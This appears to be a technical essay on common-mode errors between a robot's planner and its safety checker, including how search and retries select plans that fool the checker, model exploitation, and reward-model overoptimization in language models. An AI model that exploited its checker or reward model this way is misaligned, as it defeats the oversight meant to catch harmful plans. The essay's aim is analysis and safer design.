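Two channels may also share errors because they rely on the same data. Engineers can train a camera network to judge distance by using lidar measurements as the correct answers. If the lidar measured through glass to whatever was behind it, the camera network may learn to do the same. Learned weather models have the same problem with errors in a reanalysis. And if both channels take a kerb's position from one map, both will get it wrong when that position is out of date.

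Possenti and colleagues have published a toolkit of 94 routines that add faults to recorded sensor data at four levels of severity. Engineers could use it to add the same rain or timing error to both channels' recordings and count how often both then miss a danger. The paper gives visual examples of the faults but no such counts, and the toolkit doesn't cover ultrasound.

Counts from real driving would be better still, but companies don't seem to have published joint failure rates for separate sensor channels. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) comes closest, with a test of a single academic lidar detector on 84 minutes of recorded driving. The detector had three safety-relevant misses lasting 17 frames in total, or about 12 frames an hour. The paper's model requires a rate of 0.00005 an hour to match human drivers. According to the paper, a commercial system with several sensors should do much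 better, but a test of one lidar can't show how many of its misses a camera would have shared.

### When the pedestrian is in the right place

Adding sensors can correct the state estimate, but not a wrong prediction of what happens next. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, and a pedestrian is standing at the kerb 15 m ahead, looking at her phone. A camera channel and a radar-lidar channel both locate her to within 10 cm. If both use the same prediction model, and it predicts that she will wait, both channels will let the car continue. If she then steps out, the car needs about 16 m to stop, which is more than the 15 m it has, assuming a 0.3-second reaction time and braking at 8 m/s².

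Sensors can affect predictions indirectly. A camera may show that a pedestrian is looking at her phone, and radar may register her first step sooner because it measures speed directly. This information helps only if the prediction model uses it correctly.

Shared safety rules can also cause common-mode errors. Mobileye applies the same rules to both of its world models. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues base these rules on assumptions about other road users, such as that the car ahead will not brake harder than a set limit. If the limit is 8 m/s² and the car ahead is travelling at 30 m/s, the rules assume it needs at least 56 m to stop. If it brakes at 10 m/s², it needs only 45 m. The rules would therefore have allowed a gap 11 m too short, however accurately both world models measured it.

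Sensors on the same vehicle also have nearly the same viewpoint. A parked van that hides a child from the camera will usually hide the child from the lidar and radar too. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues have the car assume that someone may be there and could emerge at any speed up to a set limit. If the child runs faster than that, both channels can still be wrong. In a warehouse, a ceiling camera could show a person behind a rack who is hidden from every sensor on the robot.

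## Does the independence survive a planner that searches for plans the checker accepts?

Almost all measurements of shared error so far come from cases that no model selected, such as photographs, simulated radar echoes and days of weather. But a robot's checker sees only the plans that the planner picks because its own world model rates them highest. A plan can rate highest because it is good or because the model overrates it. The more plans the planner compares, the more likely it is to pick a bad one because of a large error in the model's rating.

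### Choosing the best plan

Suppose every path down a narrow aisle would leave 10 cm between the robot and a rack, below the 20 cm minimum. The planner's estimates of this clearance have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and the planner picks the path with the largest estimate. Among 100 paths, the largest error averages about 25 cm, so the chosen path's estimated clearance is about 35 cm.

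The checker's estimates have errors of the same size, with a correlation of ρ to the planner's errors on the same path. On the chosen path, the checker will therefore overestimate the clearance by ρ × 25 cm on average. If the errors are normally distributed and independent from one path to the next, the checker accepts the bad plan this often:

| Paths the planner compares | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
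| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 10 | 16% | 46% |
| 100 | 16% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 16% | 87% |

If engineers tested both checkers on random paths, each would miss 16% of the bad ones, so the checkers would look equally good. The difference appears only when a planner chooses the paths.

### Retrying until a plan passes

A correlation of zero is enough to protect the checker from the planner's search if the checker judges only one plan. But many systems replace a rejected plan with another. In *Verify2Act*, for example, the planner could offer up to nine.

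Suppose a checker rejects 95% of bad plans, independently each time. If the planner submits ten bad plans in turn, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. This happens even if the planner has no information about the checker, because stopping at the first accepted plan selects for the checker's errors.

The result is very different if the checker repeats its errors when the planner retries in the same situation. Suppose it misses every bad plan in 5% of situations and none in the rest. It will then judge the tenth plan to drive through a glass door the same way it judged the first, so retries make no difference. But it matters a great deal whether the planner offers bad plans in the same situations that the checker gets wrong.

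| Bad plans offered in turn | Random errors on each plan | Blind spot in 5% of situations, unrelated to the planner's | Blind spot in the same situations as the planner's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| 3 | 14% | 5% | 100% |
| 10 | 40% | 5% | 100% |
| 50 | 92% | 5% | 100% |

The last column is what a shared lineage can produce, for instance when both models learned from the same wrongly labelled glass doorways.

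The second column shows why low correlations can be misleading. If a checker's mistakes are nearly random, as those of the weaker language-model judges probably were, its errors will look uncorrelated with the planner's in a test with one plan per case. But the checker will still accept a bad plan if the planner tries often enough.

Real planners also offer some good plans. Let *p* be the share of good plans among the proposals, and suppose that the checker accepts good plans with probability *τ* and bad ones with probability *f*. If the robot carries out the first plan that passes, that plan is good with probability

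*pτ* / (*pτ* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the same expression as the limit on what a language model can gain by generating many answers and submitting one that a verifier accepts. With *τ* = 95% and *f* = 5%, the accepted plan is bad only 0.6% of the time if nine in ten proposals are good, but 84% of the time if only one in a hundred is good. Retries are most common in these hard situations. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found the same pattern in computer programs that had to pass a set of tests. The easy tasks needed only a few attempts, so further attempts went to harder tasks, where a program that passed was more likely to be wrong.

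Adding checks helps only if most bad plans fool a minority of the checkers. Iyengar found that a third of 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single one raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On a set of science questions, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, it reduced that share by a quarter. The condition on bad plans also applies to robots because it follows from how majorities work, but these percentages don't.

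### Policies that exploit their world model

The best evidence of how search affects a dynamics model comes from *model-based reinforcement learning*. Engineers let a *policy* (a rule for choosing actions) practise inside a world model, and reinforce whatever the model predicts will succeed. The policy can then improve its predicted results by finding actions whose outcomes the model gets wrong, which researchers call *model exploitation*. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of agents that reach the end of a simulated maze by passing through its walls.

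*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls two models exploitable if one predicts that policy A will do better than policy B and the other predicts the reverse. It proves that if one model fails to distinguish some policies that the other ranks differently, the two must also rank some pair in opposite orders, unless one of them predicts the same result for every policy. The proof applies to tasks with finitely many states and actions, and assumes that any policy is allowed, including those that change over time. It shows that a reversed pair exists, but not that a planner will find it or that the mistake will be serious.

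In practice, training a policy on a world model's predictions can make the policy much worse. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) reports an attempt to reproduce a method that alternates between improving a world model and training a policy on its predictions. On one simulated robot task, the policy's success rate fell from 59% to 46% after one round and to 14% after two.

Other results are more encouraging. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) trained policies in seven learned world models, and every policy improved on two simulated tasks, though less than policies trained directly in the simulator. However, the published scores are each policy's best during training, so they would not show a later decline. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found that predicted and actual results stayed close for a simple pendulum-like robot, probably because the system predicted only a short way ahead and replanned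 at every step. According to *WoVR* (2026), short predictions help because early errors accumulate in long ones until the model can show a success that would not have happened.

Many learned models are also too optimistic before any policy has exploited them. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, ran altered versions of successful robot actions in a simulator to see which failed. One published world model predicted success for 79% of the 484 that failed. Its average score was 0.601 for failing actions and 0.603 for successful ones, so using it to choose between them would be about as good as chance.

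Driving logs leave out collisions, as described earlier, which can cause this optimism. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested two driving models on the moments before real crashes, and they often predicted that nothing would happen. A planner and a checker built on these two models would probably accept some of the same fatal plans.

But learned models differ in how optimistic they are. In *MiraBench* (2026), human reviewers found an optimistic bias in 83% of one robot model's videos and in only 3% of a general video model's. The figures are uncertain because they come from about 30 videos per model, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the choice of checker matters.

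### What more failures in the data can repair

Xu and colleagues tried to reduce these errors by training the world model on failures from the altered action sequences. The share of the 484 failures that it wrongly predicted would succeed fell to between 30% and 43%, depending on the training run. In the run that reached 30%, the model also wrongly predicted failure for 38% of successful sequences, compared with 31% for a model trained without the failures. Using the model trained on failures to pick the best of several plans had no statistically established benefit.

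The kind of failure matters too. Xu and colleagues compared two sets of 140 failures, one made by altering successful runs and one of ordinary failures by a policy. The altered runs widened the gap between the scores of successful and failing actions to 0.124, while the ordinary failures widened it only to 0.014. This is probably because an altered run begins the same way as a successful one, so the model can learn how a different action changes the result. A planner makes the same comparison when it searches. If the data contain only one action for each situation, a model can fit them perfectly while ignoring the action.

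### What ensembles fix and what they leave

Engineers often train several dynamics models and treat their disagreement as a warning. If one model overrates a plan by accident, the others probably won't, so averaging their predictions or penalising disagreement removes much of the error. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) reports that using a group of dynamics models significantly reduced the experience an agent needed to learn a task. However, Bhamidipaty and colleagues note that the penalties keep a policy away from unfamiliar situations, including ones it could have handled.

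Disagreement among an ensemble's members can't reveal an error they all make. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested a published ensemble of five models that predict how a four-legged robot moves. A hundred steps ahead, errors tended to be larger where the members disagreed more, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But the ensemble greatly understated the size of the errors. About 68% of them should have been within one standard deviation of the prediction, and only 4.6% were. One cause was that the program fed the members' average prediction back to all of them after every step. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, 33% of the errors were within one standard deviation. The five members also share the main part of their network, so they can't disagree about anything that part leaves out.

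*WorldGym* (2025) found a similar problem when it used a world model to evaluate policies. The model ranked the policies correctly but greatly overestimated how often unfamiliar ones would succeed. A correct ranking helps in choosing between policies, but a checker with a fixed risk limit also needs accurate risk estimates. Singh used recorded movements, not actions that a policy had chosen for their high ratings, so even the good ranking might not hold when a planner searches for highly rated actions.

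The most detailed study of ensembles under search is older and concerns language models. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues studied *reward models*, which are networks that score answers as a human reader would. A language model optimized for high scores plays a similar role to a planner, and its reward model to a checker. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five networks with different seeds and fine-tuned each five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. These were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data.

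The reward models began to differ once one of them was used to pick the answers it scored highest. Reward models built from the same pretrained network as that one also overrated the chosen answers, while those built from a different pretrained network scored them significantly lower. The same difference appeared when ensembles were used to pick summaries. A larger model, acting as judge, preferred the chosen summaries to the original language model's 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that differed only in fine-tuning seed, and 90% with five that differed in pretraining seed. Each pretraining seed also drew a different sample of text, so some of the improvement may come from the data.

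All the reward models in the ensemble still shared some errors, and training a language model on their scores amplified them. The share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the human-rated examples to roughly 50%, and summaries became twice as long. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushed the language model's outputs far from the examples the reward models had learned from, and that the reward models all misjudged these unfamiliar outputs in the same way.

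Research on image classifiers also gives little reason to rely on a new architecture for independence. Inputs optimised to mislead one network often mislead others, including some with a different design. The effect may be weaker for plans, because a planner controls only the robot's actions, not every pixel that the checker receives. But the planner also optimises against a network, so it could find plans that mislead both models without anyone intending it.

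### Three ways to use the same checker

The owner can use the checker as a **held-out test**. The planner's developers never see its results, it checks one plan per situation, and the robot stops safely if the plan fails the check. The search then selects only for the planner's errors, so bad plans pass the checker only to the extent that it shares those errors. This is the safest of the three designs, but it causes the most stops.

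The checker's miss rate can still change when the planner improves. Iyengar compared language models by running the programs they wrote through a fixed set of tests. The tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those written by the much stronger GPT-4o. A better planner may likewise make fewer mistakes, but the checker may miss a larger share of them.

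If the robot consults the checker repeatedly, the chance of a random error grows with each check, as in the retry example, so limiting retries helps. The planner can also record rejected plans and avoid submitting similar ones, but this makes it search more widely for a plan the checker will accept.

The riskiest design is to train the planner on the checker's verdicts. Even a blind spot that only the checker had can then become a shared one. Suppose the checker can't detect stacks of soft foam. A planner rewarded for short, accepted routes may learn to drive through them in every aisle that has foam. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, training on scores moved the language model much further from its original behaviour than picking the best of several answers did, and in some cases the larger judge's scores fell while the training scores kept rising.

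Their results also show why a second checker needs to be trained on different data from the first. They evaluated the trained language models with two judges, one that had learned from the same human preferences as the reward models and another, PaLM 2, that had not. The PaLM 2 evaluations revealed more cases where further training made the answers worse.

Engineers can unintentionally train a planner on the checker's verdicts by adjusting it after every rejection and keeping the version that passes most often. This is also a search for plans the checker accepts, only slower. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends evaluating policies independently in the physical world rather than relying on their results in imagination.

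### Which differences should hold up under search

No one seems to have measured how often a robot's planner and checker make the same errors as the planner searches harder, so the answer for each source of diversity rests on reasoning rather than measurement.

The errors of a different **sensor** should stay largely independent under this search. Comparing a thousand paths instead of ten gives the planner more chances to find a gap that exists only in its camera-based map, but the glass still reflects just as much ultrasound. Retries weaken this protection if they send the robot towards things that ultrasound detects poorly, such as the foam.

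A **physics-based simulator** should also remain an independent checker if it has its own state estimate and its own measurements of quantities such as friction. Searching through a learned model finds plans that benefit from the neural network's quirks, which the simulator's equations don't share. But if the planner was trained in the same simulator, it may already have learned to exploit the simulator's errors.

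Different **training data** should help if they include failures missing from the planner's data. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* supports this with a small search, in which a model trained on both accident videos and ordinary driving chose the better of two plans more reliably than one of the optimistic models did. If both datasets leave out the same failures, searching harder will probably lead both models to the same mistakes.

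A new **seed** or **architecture** should do less well, since it changed few errors even on ordinary data. Either can remove one network's accidental overratings, as the reward-model ensembles did, but an extensive search tends to reach plans unlike anything in the shared data, where all the networks have to extrapolate.

A separate team should still protect against mistakes in the planner's code, but not against a shared specification that leaves out glass. With that specification, the planner will keep finding the short route through the door, and the checker will keep accepting it.

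## How can independence be tested before it is relied on?

The most direct way to test a planner and its checker is to run both on many plans and count the joint failures, meaning harmful plans that the planner proposes and the checker accepts. Suppose there are none in *n* trials. If the true joint rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*),

which is 5% when *np* = 3. The 95% upper bound on the joint rate is therefore about 3/*n*, and a claim of one in a million needs three million trials without a joint failure. If each takes ten seconds, that keeps one robot busy for almost a year. A single joint failure raises the requirement to 4.7 million.

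Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider random testing credible for failure rates down to about one in 10,000, provided that test cases come up as often as they do in real operation and the method for checking the results is sound.

Ordinary test sets are usually far too small to show whether two models fail independently. Suppose one plan in 50,000 leads through a glass door, and both models always miss the glass. Their joint failure rate is then at least 20 in a million, but a test set of 10,000 plans has an 82% chance of containing no such door. A pair of models that misses glass would therefore usually get the same score as a pair that doesn't. Even if the test set includes a glass door, people may have labelled the doorway as free floor, and both models would then be marked correct.

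A clean record also applies only to the versions tested. Bloomfield and colleagues took a neural network that detects attacks in computer traffic and retrained it on twice as much data. Its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but 784 of the 170,603 test items went from right to wrong, and these made up nearly half of the remaining errors. They warn that a retrained camera network might likewise stop compensating for some weakness of a lidar. An update that improves the planner on average can therefore create a new common-mode error.

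### Tests that need fewer trials

Finding a shared error takes far fewer trials than showing that none exist. If both models always miss glass, a test with one glass door is enough to reveal it, so it makes sense to test known hard cases first.

These tests can also support a limited bound. Suppose one plan in 1,000 involves a glass door, and 300 varied glass-door trials produce no joint failure. The upper bound on the joint failure rate for glass doors is 3/300, or 1%, so they add at most 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, to the overall joint rate. Ordinary trials would need 300,000 plans to establish that. The calculation assumes that the owner knows how common glass doors are and that the 300 trials resemble the doors the robot will meet. It does not cover hazards that nobody listed.

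*Fault injection* means deliberately corrupting one input or component and checking whether both models are misled. For example, an engineer can park the robot in front of the glass door and delete the door from the planner's map. If the checker then accepts a path through the door, it probably depends on that map. If it rejects the path, it has some other way of detecting the glass. Faults in training data take longer to inject, because engineers have to mislabel some doors and retrain both models.

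Nuclear engineers do something similar on paper. In *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1994, Preckshot has the analyst divide the system into blocks, such as computers or networks. The analyst then assumes that all identical blocks fail at once and produce the most harmful credible output, while the other blocks respond correctly to whatever they receive. If the remaining equipment would still protect the plant, the analyst moves on to the next set of blocks. The analyst doesn't need to know why a block would fail, which makes the method useful for neural networks, whose possible faults can't be listed.

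Fault injection shows where a fault would spread, but not how often it will occur. It also assumes that the injected faults resemble real ones, which is hard to guarantee in a simulator. Bloomfield and colleagues tested a self-driving golf cart in a simulator and in a room with the real cart on rollers. The cart's lidar was part of a safety monitor meant to cover the camera's blind spot. In the room, but never in the simulator, the lidar either missed an obstacle in that blind spot or measured its distance poorly.

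To find out which difference between the models matters, engineers can change one source of diversity at a time. Starting from a copy of the planner's model, they build one checker with new training data, another with a new sensor, and so on. They then run all the checkers on the same planner failures, including some that only an extensive search finds. Distinguishing a checker that misses 40% of these failures from one that misses 60% takes roughly 100 distinct failures, not repeated frames of the same door. Engineers also need to build several checkers of each kind, because one pair can differ greatly from the average, as happened with Knight and Leveson's programs.

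Changing one source of diversity at a time assumes that each has an effect by itself. For example, an ultrasound sensor won't help a network whose training labels mark glass doorways as free floor, and correct labels won't help if the camera image contains no trace of the glass. Either change could look worthless alone, even though the two together would solve the problem. To find such combinations, engineers can also start with a checker that differs in every respect and restore one shared part at a time.

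The tests have to be repeatable too. Timing problems in Bloomfield and colleagues' simulator made the same test run differently each time. In such a simulator, an apparent difference between two checkers may come entirely from variation between runs.

### The lineage audit

Before choosing which faults to inject, the owner needs a list of everything the two models share. Designers easily overlook shared parts that process data before it reaches the diverse ones. Littlewood and Rushby cite the 2008 accident involving an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia. Airbus uses diverse software for flight control, but the software that removed false spikes from the angle-of-attack readings had no diverse backup, and its algorithm was poor.

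| Item to list | How the models may share it unnoticed | A test that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Two suppliers resell the same recordings | Search for duplicates, then test situations missing from both |
| Label source | Two contractors follow the same labelling guide | Measure some doorways physically and compare |
| Map | Both models load the same building plan | Move a rack without updating the plan |
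| Encoder | Both teams started from the same public network | Find scenes that the encoder can't tell apart |
| Simulator | The checker runs on the engine that produced the planner's training data | Compare braking on a real wet floor |
| Specification | Both teams received the same list of obstacles | Ask someone who hasn't seen the list to write another |
| State estimate | The checker takes its list of objects from the planner | Delete an object from the planner's list |

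Nuclear guidance offers a more systematic way to compare two systems. Preckshot sorts their differences into six attributes (design, equipment, function, people, signals and software) and ranks the options within each by how much they should help. For signals, measuring different quantities through different physical effects ranks highest, and adding a second set of similar sensors ranks lowest. For software, using different algorithms ranks highest and using a different programming language ranks lowest, which is consistent with what Ron and colleagues found with coding agents. Preckshot also warns that two suppliers may sell the same circuit board under different labels.

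Reactor operators found this method difficult to apply, partly because it didn't tell them how much diversity was enough. NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2010) addresses that question with seven revised attributes and three basic strategies. One strategy pairs analogue with digital equipment, another two distinct digital technologies, and the third different microprocessors. All three also include different design companies, functions and signals. The strategies are based on what nuclear plants and other industries do, not on measured joint failure rates. Neither the original nor the revised attributes include training data or labels, so the owner of a learned world model has to add them.

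The car safety standard ISO 26262 calls for an analysis of dependent failures. This covers common-cause failures and cascading failures, in which one part's failure makes another fail. A checker with its own sensor and training data could still stop working if a fault in the planner's software overwrote the checker's map or used up its computing time.

An audit can identify origins that models share, but it does not show whether they make the same errors. It can also miss shared origins, because suppliers may not disclose what their models descend from. Each shared item is therefore a reason to run a test, and finding no shared items does not prove independence.

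### What a shared fraction costs

The β-factor, or share of failures with a common cause, gives a quick estimate of how much the remaining sharing matters. If each model fails at a rate *p* and the other failures are independent, then

P(both fail) ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)².

With *p* = 0.001 and β = 10%, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is 0.0000008. The models therefore fail together about once in 10,000 cases, rather than the once in a million expected if their failures were independent. Even if the engineers removed every failure that only one model has, the joint rate would still be one in 10,000.

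Handbook values for β can be too low. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. It suggests values of 11–20% for valves, fire dampers, detectors and transmitters, compared with 5–7% in an earlier industry handbook. For some types of equipment, certain installations had no common-cause failures while others had a great many.

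These values are for hardware, as is the method for common-cause failures in IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic systems. World models don't corrode or wear out, so their closest equivalent is the share of the planner's failures that the checker repeats. In the experiments described earlier, this share was 2.5% for programs from two universities and 83% for image classifiers that differed only in their seed, though some of the 83% was chance overlap between inaccurate models. The range is so wide that an owner can't assume another system's value applies.

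Measuring this share can still take millions of trials when the planner rarely fails. If the planner fails once in 10,000 plans and the checker catches all of 300 representative planner failures, the upper bounds multiply to roughly 0.0001 × 0.01, or one in a million. However, the planner has to make about three million plans to produce those 300 failures. Engineers can collect failures faster by searching for them, but failures found that way don't represent ordinary use.

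### A checker that might be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to avoid measuring the overlap if the checker is so simple that it might have no faults. The UK's Sizewell B nuclear plant, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor, prompted their work. One system has about 100,000 lines of code, and the other is hard-wired and much simpler. Their argument applies to a planner and a checker as follows.

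1. Let p_A be the probability that the planner fails on a random case. Let p_B be the probability that the checker is *imperfect*, meaning that there is at least one case on which it would fail.
2. A perfect checker never fails, so a joint failure requires both a planner failure and an imperfect checker.
3. Assume the worst, that an imperfect checker fails whenever the planner does.
4. Whether the checker is perfect doesn't change from case to case. If p_A and p_B are known, learning that the checker is imperfect gives no information about whether the planner will fail on this case. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

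P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B.

With p_A = 0.001 and p_B = 0.01, the joint rate is at most one in 100,000. This bound doesn't include the covariance of the difficulty functions, because the difficulty of a case doesn't affect whether the checker is perfect.

In practice, nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and a mistake in the requirements could affect both parts. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability *C* that such a common fault exists, and assume that both parts always fail if it does. They suggest one in 100,000 for *C*, based on a limit that UK nuclear assessors use, which brings the total to about two in 100,000. If p_A and p_B were both one in 10,000, their product would be one in 100 million, but *C* would keep the total above one in 100,000.

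Littlewood and Povyakalo treat the uncertainty differently in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*. Littlewood and Rushby summarise their approach as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below one in 10,000 and 90% confident that p_B is too, they can be at least 85% confident that the joint rate is below one in 100 million.

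A learned world model used as the checker can't lower the bound if it has any known error that matters for safety. It is then certainly imperfect, so p_B is 1 and the bound equals the planner's own failure rate, even though the checker may catch many mistakes.

A physics-based simulator looks more promising, because engineers can sometimes prove that its code follows its specification. But the specification describes floors, crates and people only approximately. Littlewood and Rushby raise this problem for aircraft monitors. They argue that a monitor's rules model an external reality and may fit some situations better than others, so how well they fit is a matter of reliability, not perfection.

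One example is American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, where a monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft was stalling and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor correctly followed its rule and triggered a reset that temporarily blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover.

One part of a checker could still be simple enough to be perfect. A short program could take a map, a path and a minimum distance, and reject the path if it came too close to anything on the map. Littlewood and Rushby's bound for a system with such a monitor has the form

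*M* + p_A × p_B,

where *M* is the rate of failures caused by mechanisms that the two parts share, such as sensors. If a shared map causes a joint failure in one case in 10,000, the total is at least one in 10,000, even if engineers have proved the program correct.

The argument holds up fairly well against a planner that searches, because it already assumes that an imperfect checker accepts every harmful plan. However, p_A has to come from plans the planner actually chooses, and the independence in step 4 no longer holds if engineers train the planner on the checker's verdicts.

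A world model rich enough to predict the results of real plans seems unlikely to meet all these conditions. A mechanical limit that keeps the robot too slow to break glass might meet them, but it needs no world model and can't tell a good plan from a bad one.

### When the models disagree

A checker that differs more from the planner will usually disagree with it more often, so the owner has to decide in advance what the robot does when they disagree. Törngren and colleagues want their supervisor to bring the car to a state of minimal risk, and point out that stopping can be dangerous in a tunnel or in the fast lane of a motorway. A warehouse robot has more options. It can slow down, look at the doorway from another angle and, if the models still disagree, ask a person.

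The number of false alarms that the owner can afford depends on how good the planner is. Let *h* be the share of plans that would do harm, *q* the share of those that the checker catches, and *f* the share of safe plans it rejects. If an accident costs *L* and a needless stop costs *S*, the checker's benefits outweigh the cost of its false alarms roughly when

*f* < *hqL*/*S*.

Suppose an accident costs as much as 1,000 needless stops, and the checker catches 90% of harmful plans.

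| Harmful plans from the planner | Highest affordable share of safe plans rejected | Needless stops per harmful plan caught, if the checker rejects 2% of safe plans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 22 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 220 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% | 2,200 |
| 1 in a million | 0.09% | 22,000 |

A checker that is worth having today may therefore do more harm than good once the planner improves. Adding checkers makes the problem worse unless they all reject the same safe plans. Three checkers that each reject 2% of safe plans will together reject 2% if they reject the same ones, but 5.9% if their false alarms are independent. Diversity that keeps the checkers from missing the same harmful plans may also keep their false alarms from coinciding.

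Some false alarms are easy to filter out. A golf cart built by Bloomfield and colleagues sometimes classified an object at a safe distance as too close, and a single brake signal brought it to a complete stop. Bloomfield and colleagues propose waiting for several signals in a row before braking. If a system processes ten frames per second and 1% of frames produce a false signal at random, there would be 360 false signals an hour, but three in a row would occur only about once in 28 hours. Waiting for two more frames takes 0.2 seconds, during which a robot moving at 2 m/s travels 40 cm. A false obstacle that persists from frame to frame will still stop the robot.

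Relying on a monitor is riskier when the system it checks controls whether its alarms count. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 lost power over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, though other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate monitor could detect low fuel, but the warning computer disregarded it unless both fuel-control computers had failed. One of those two could no longer send its commands but was still classed as the healthier one. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers suppressed the monitor's warnings to avoid false alarms. They expect that monitoring how the fuel was distributed among the tanks instead would have given a much earlier warning and few false alarms.

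A log of disagreements helps find the models' separate mistakes, but it can't contain common-mode errors, because the models agree when they make the same mistake. To find those, someone has to check a random sample of the plans that both models accepted against the actual doorways.
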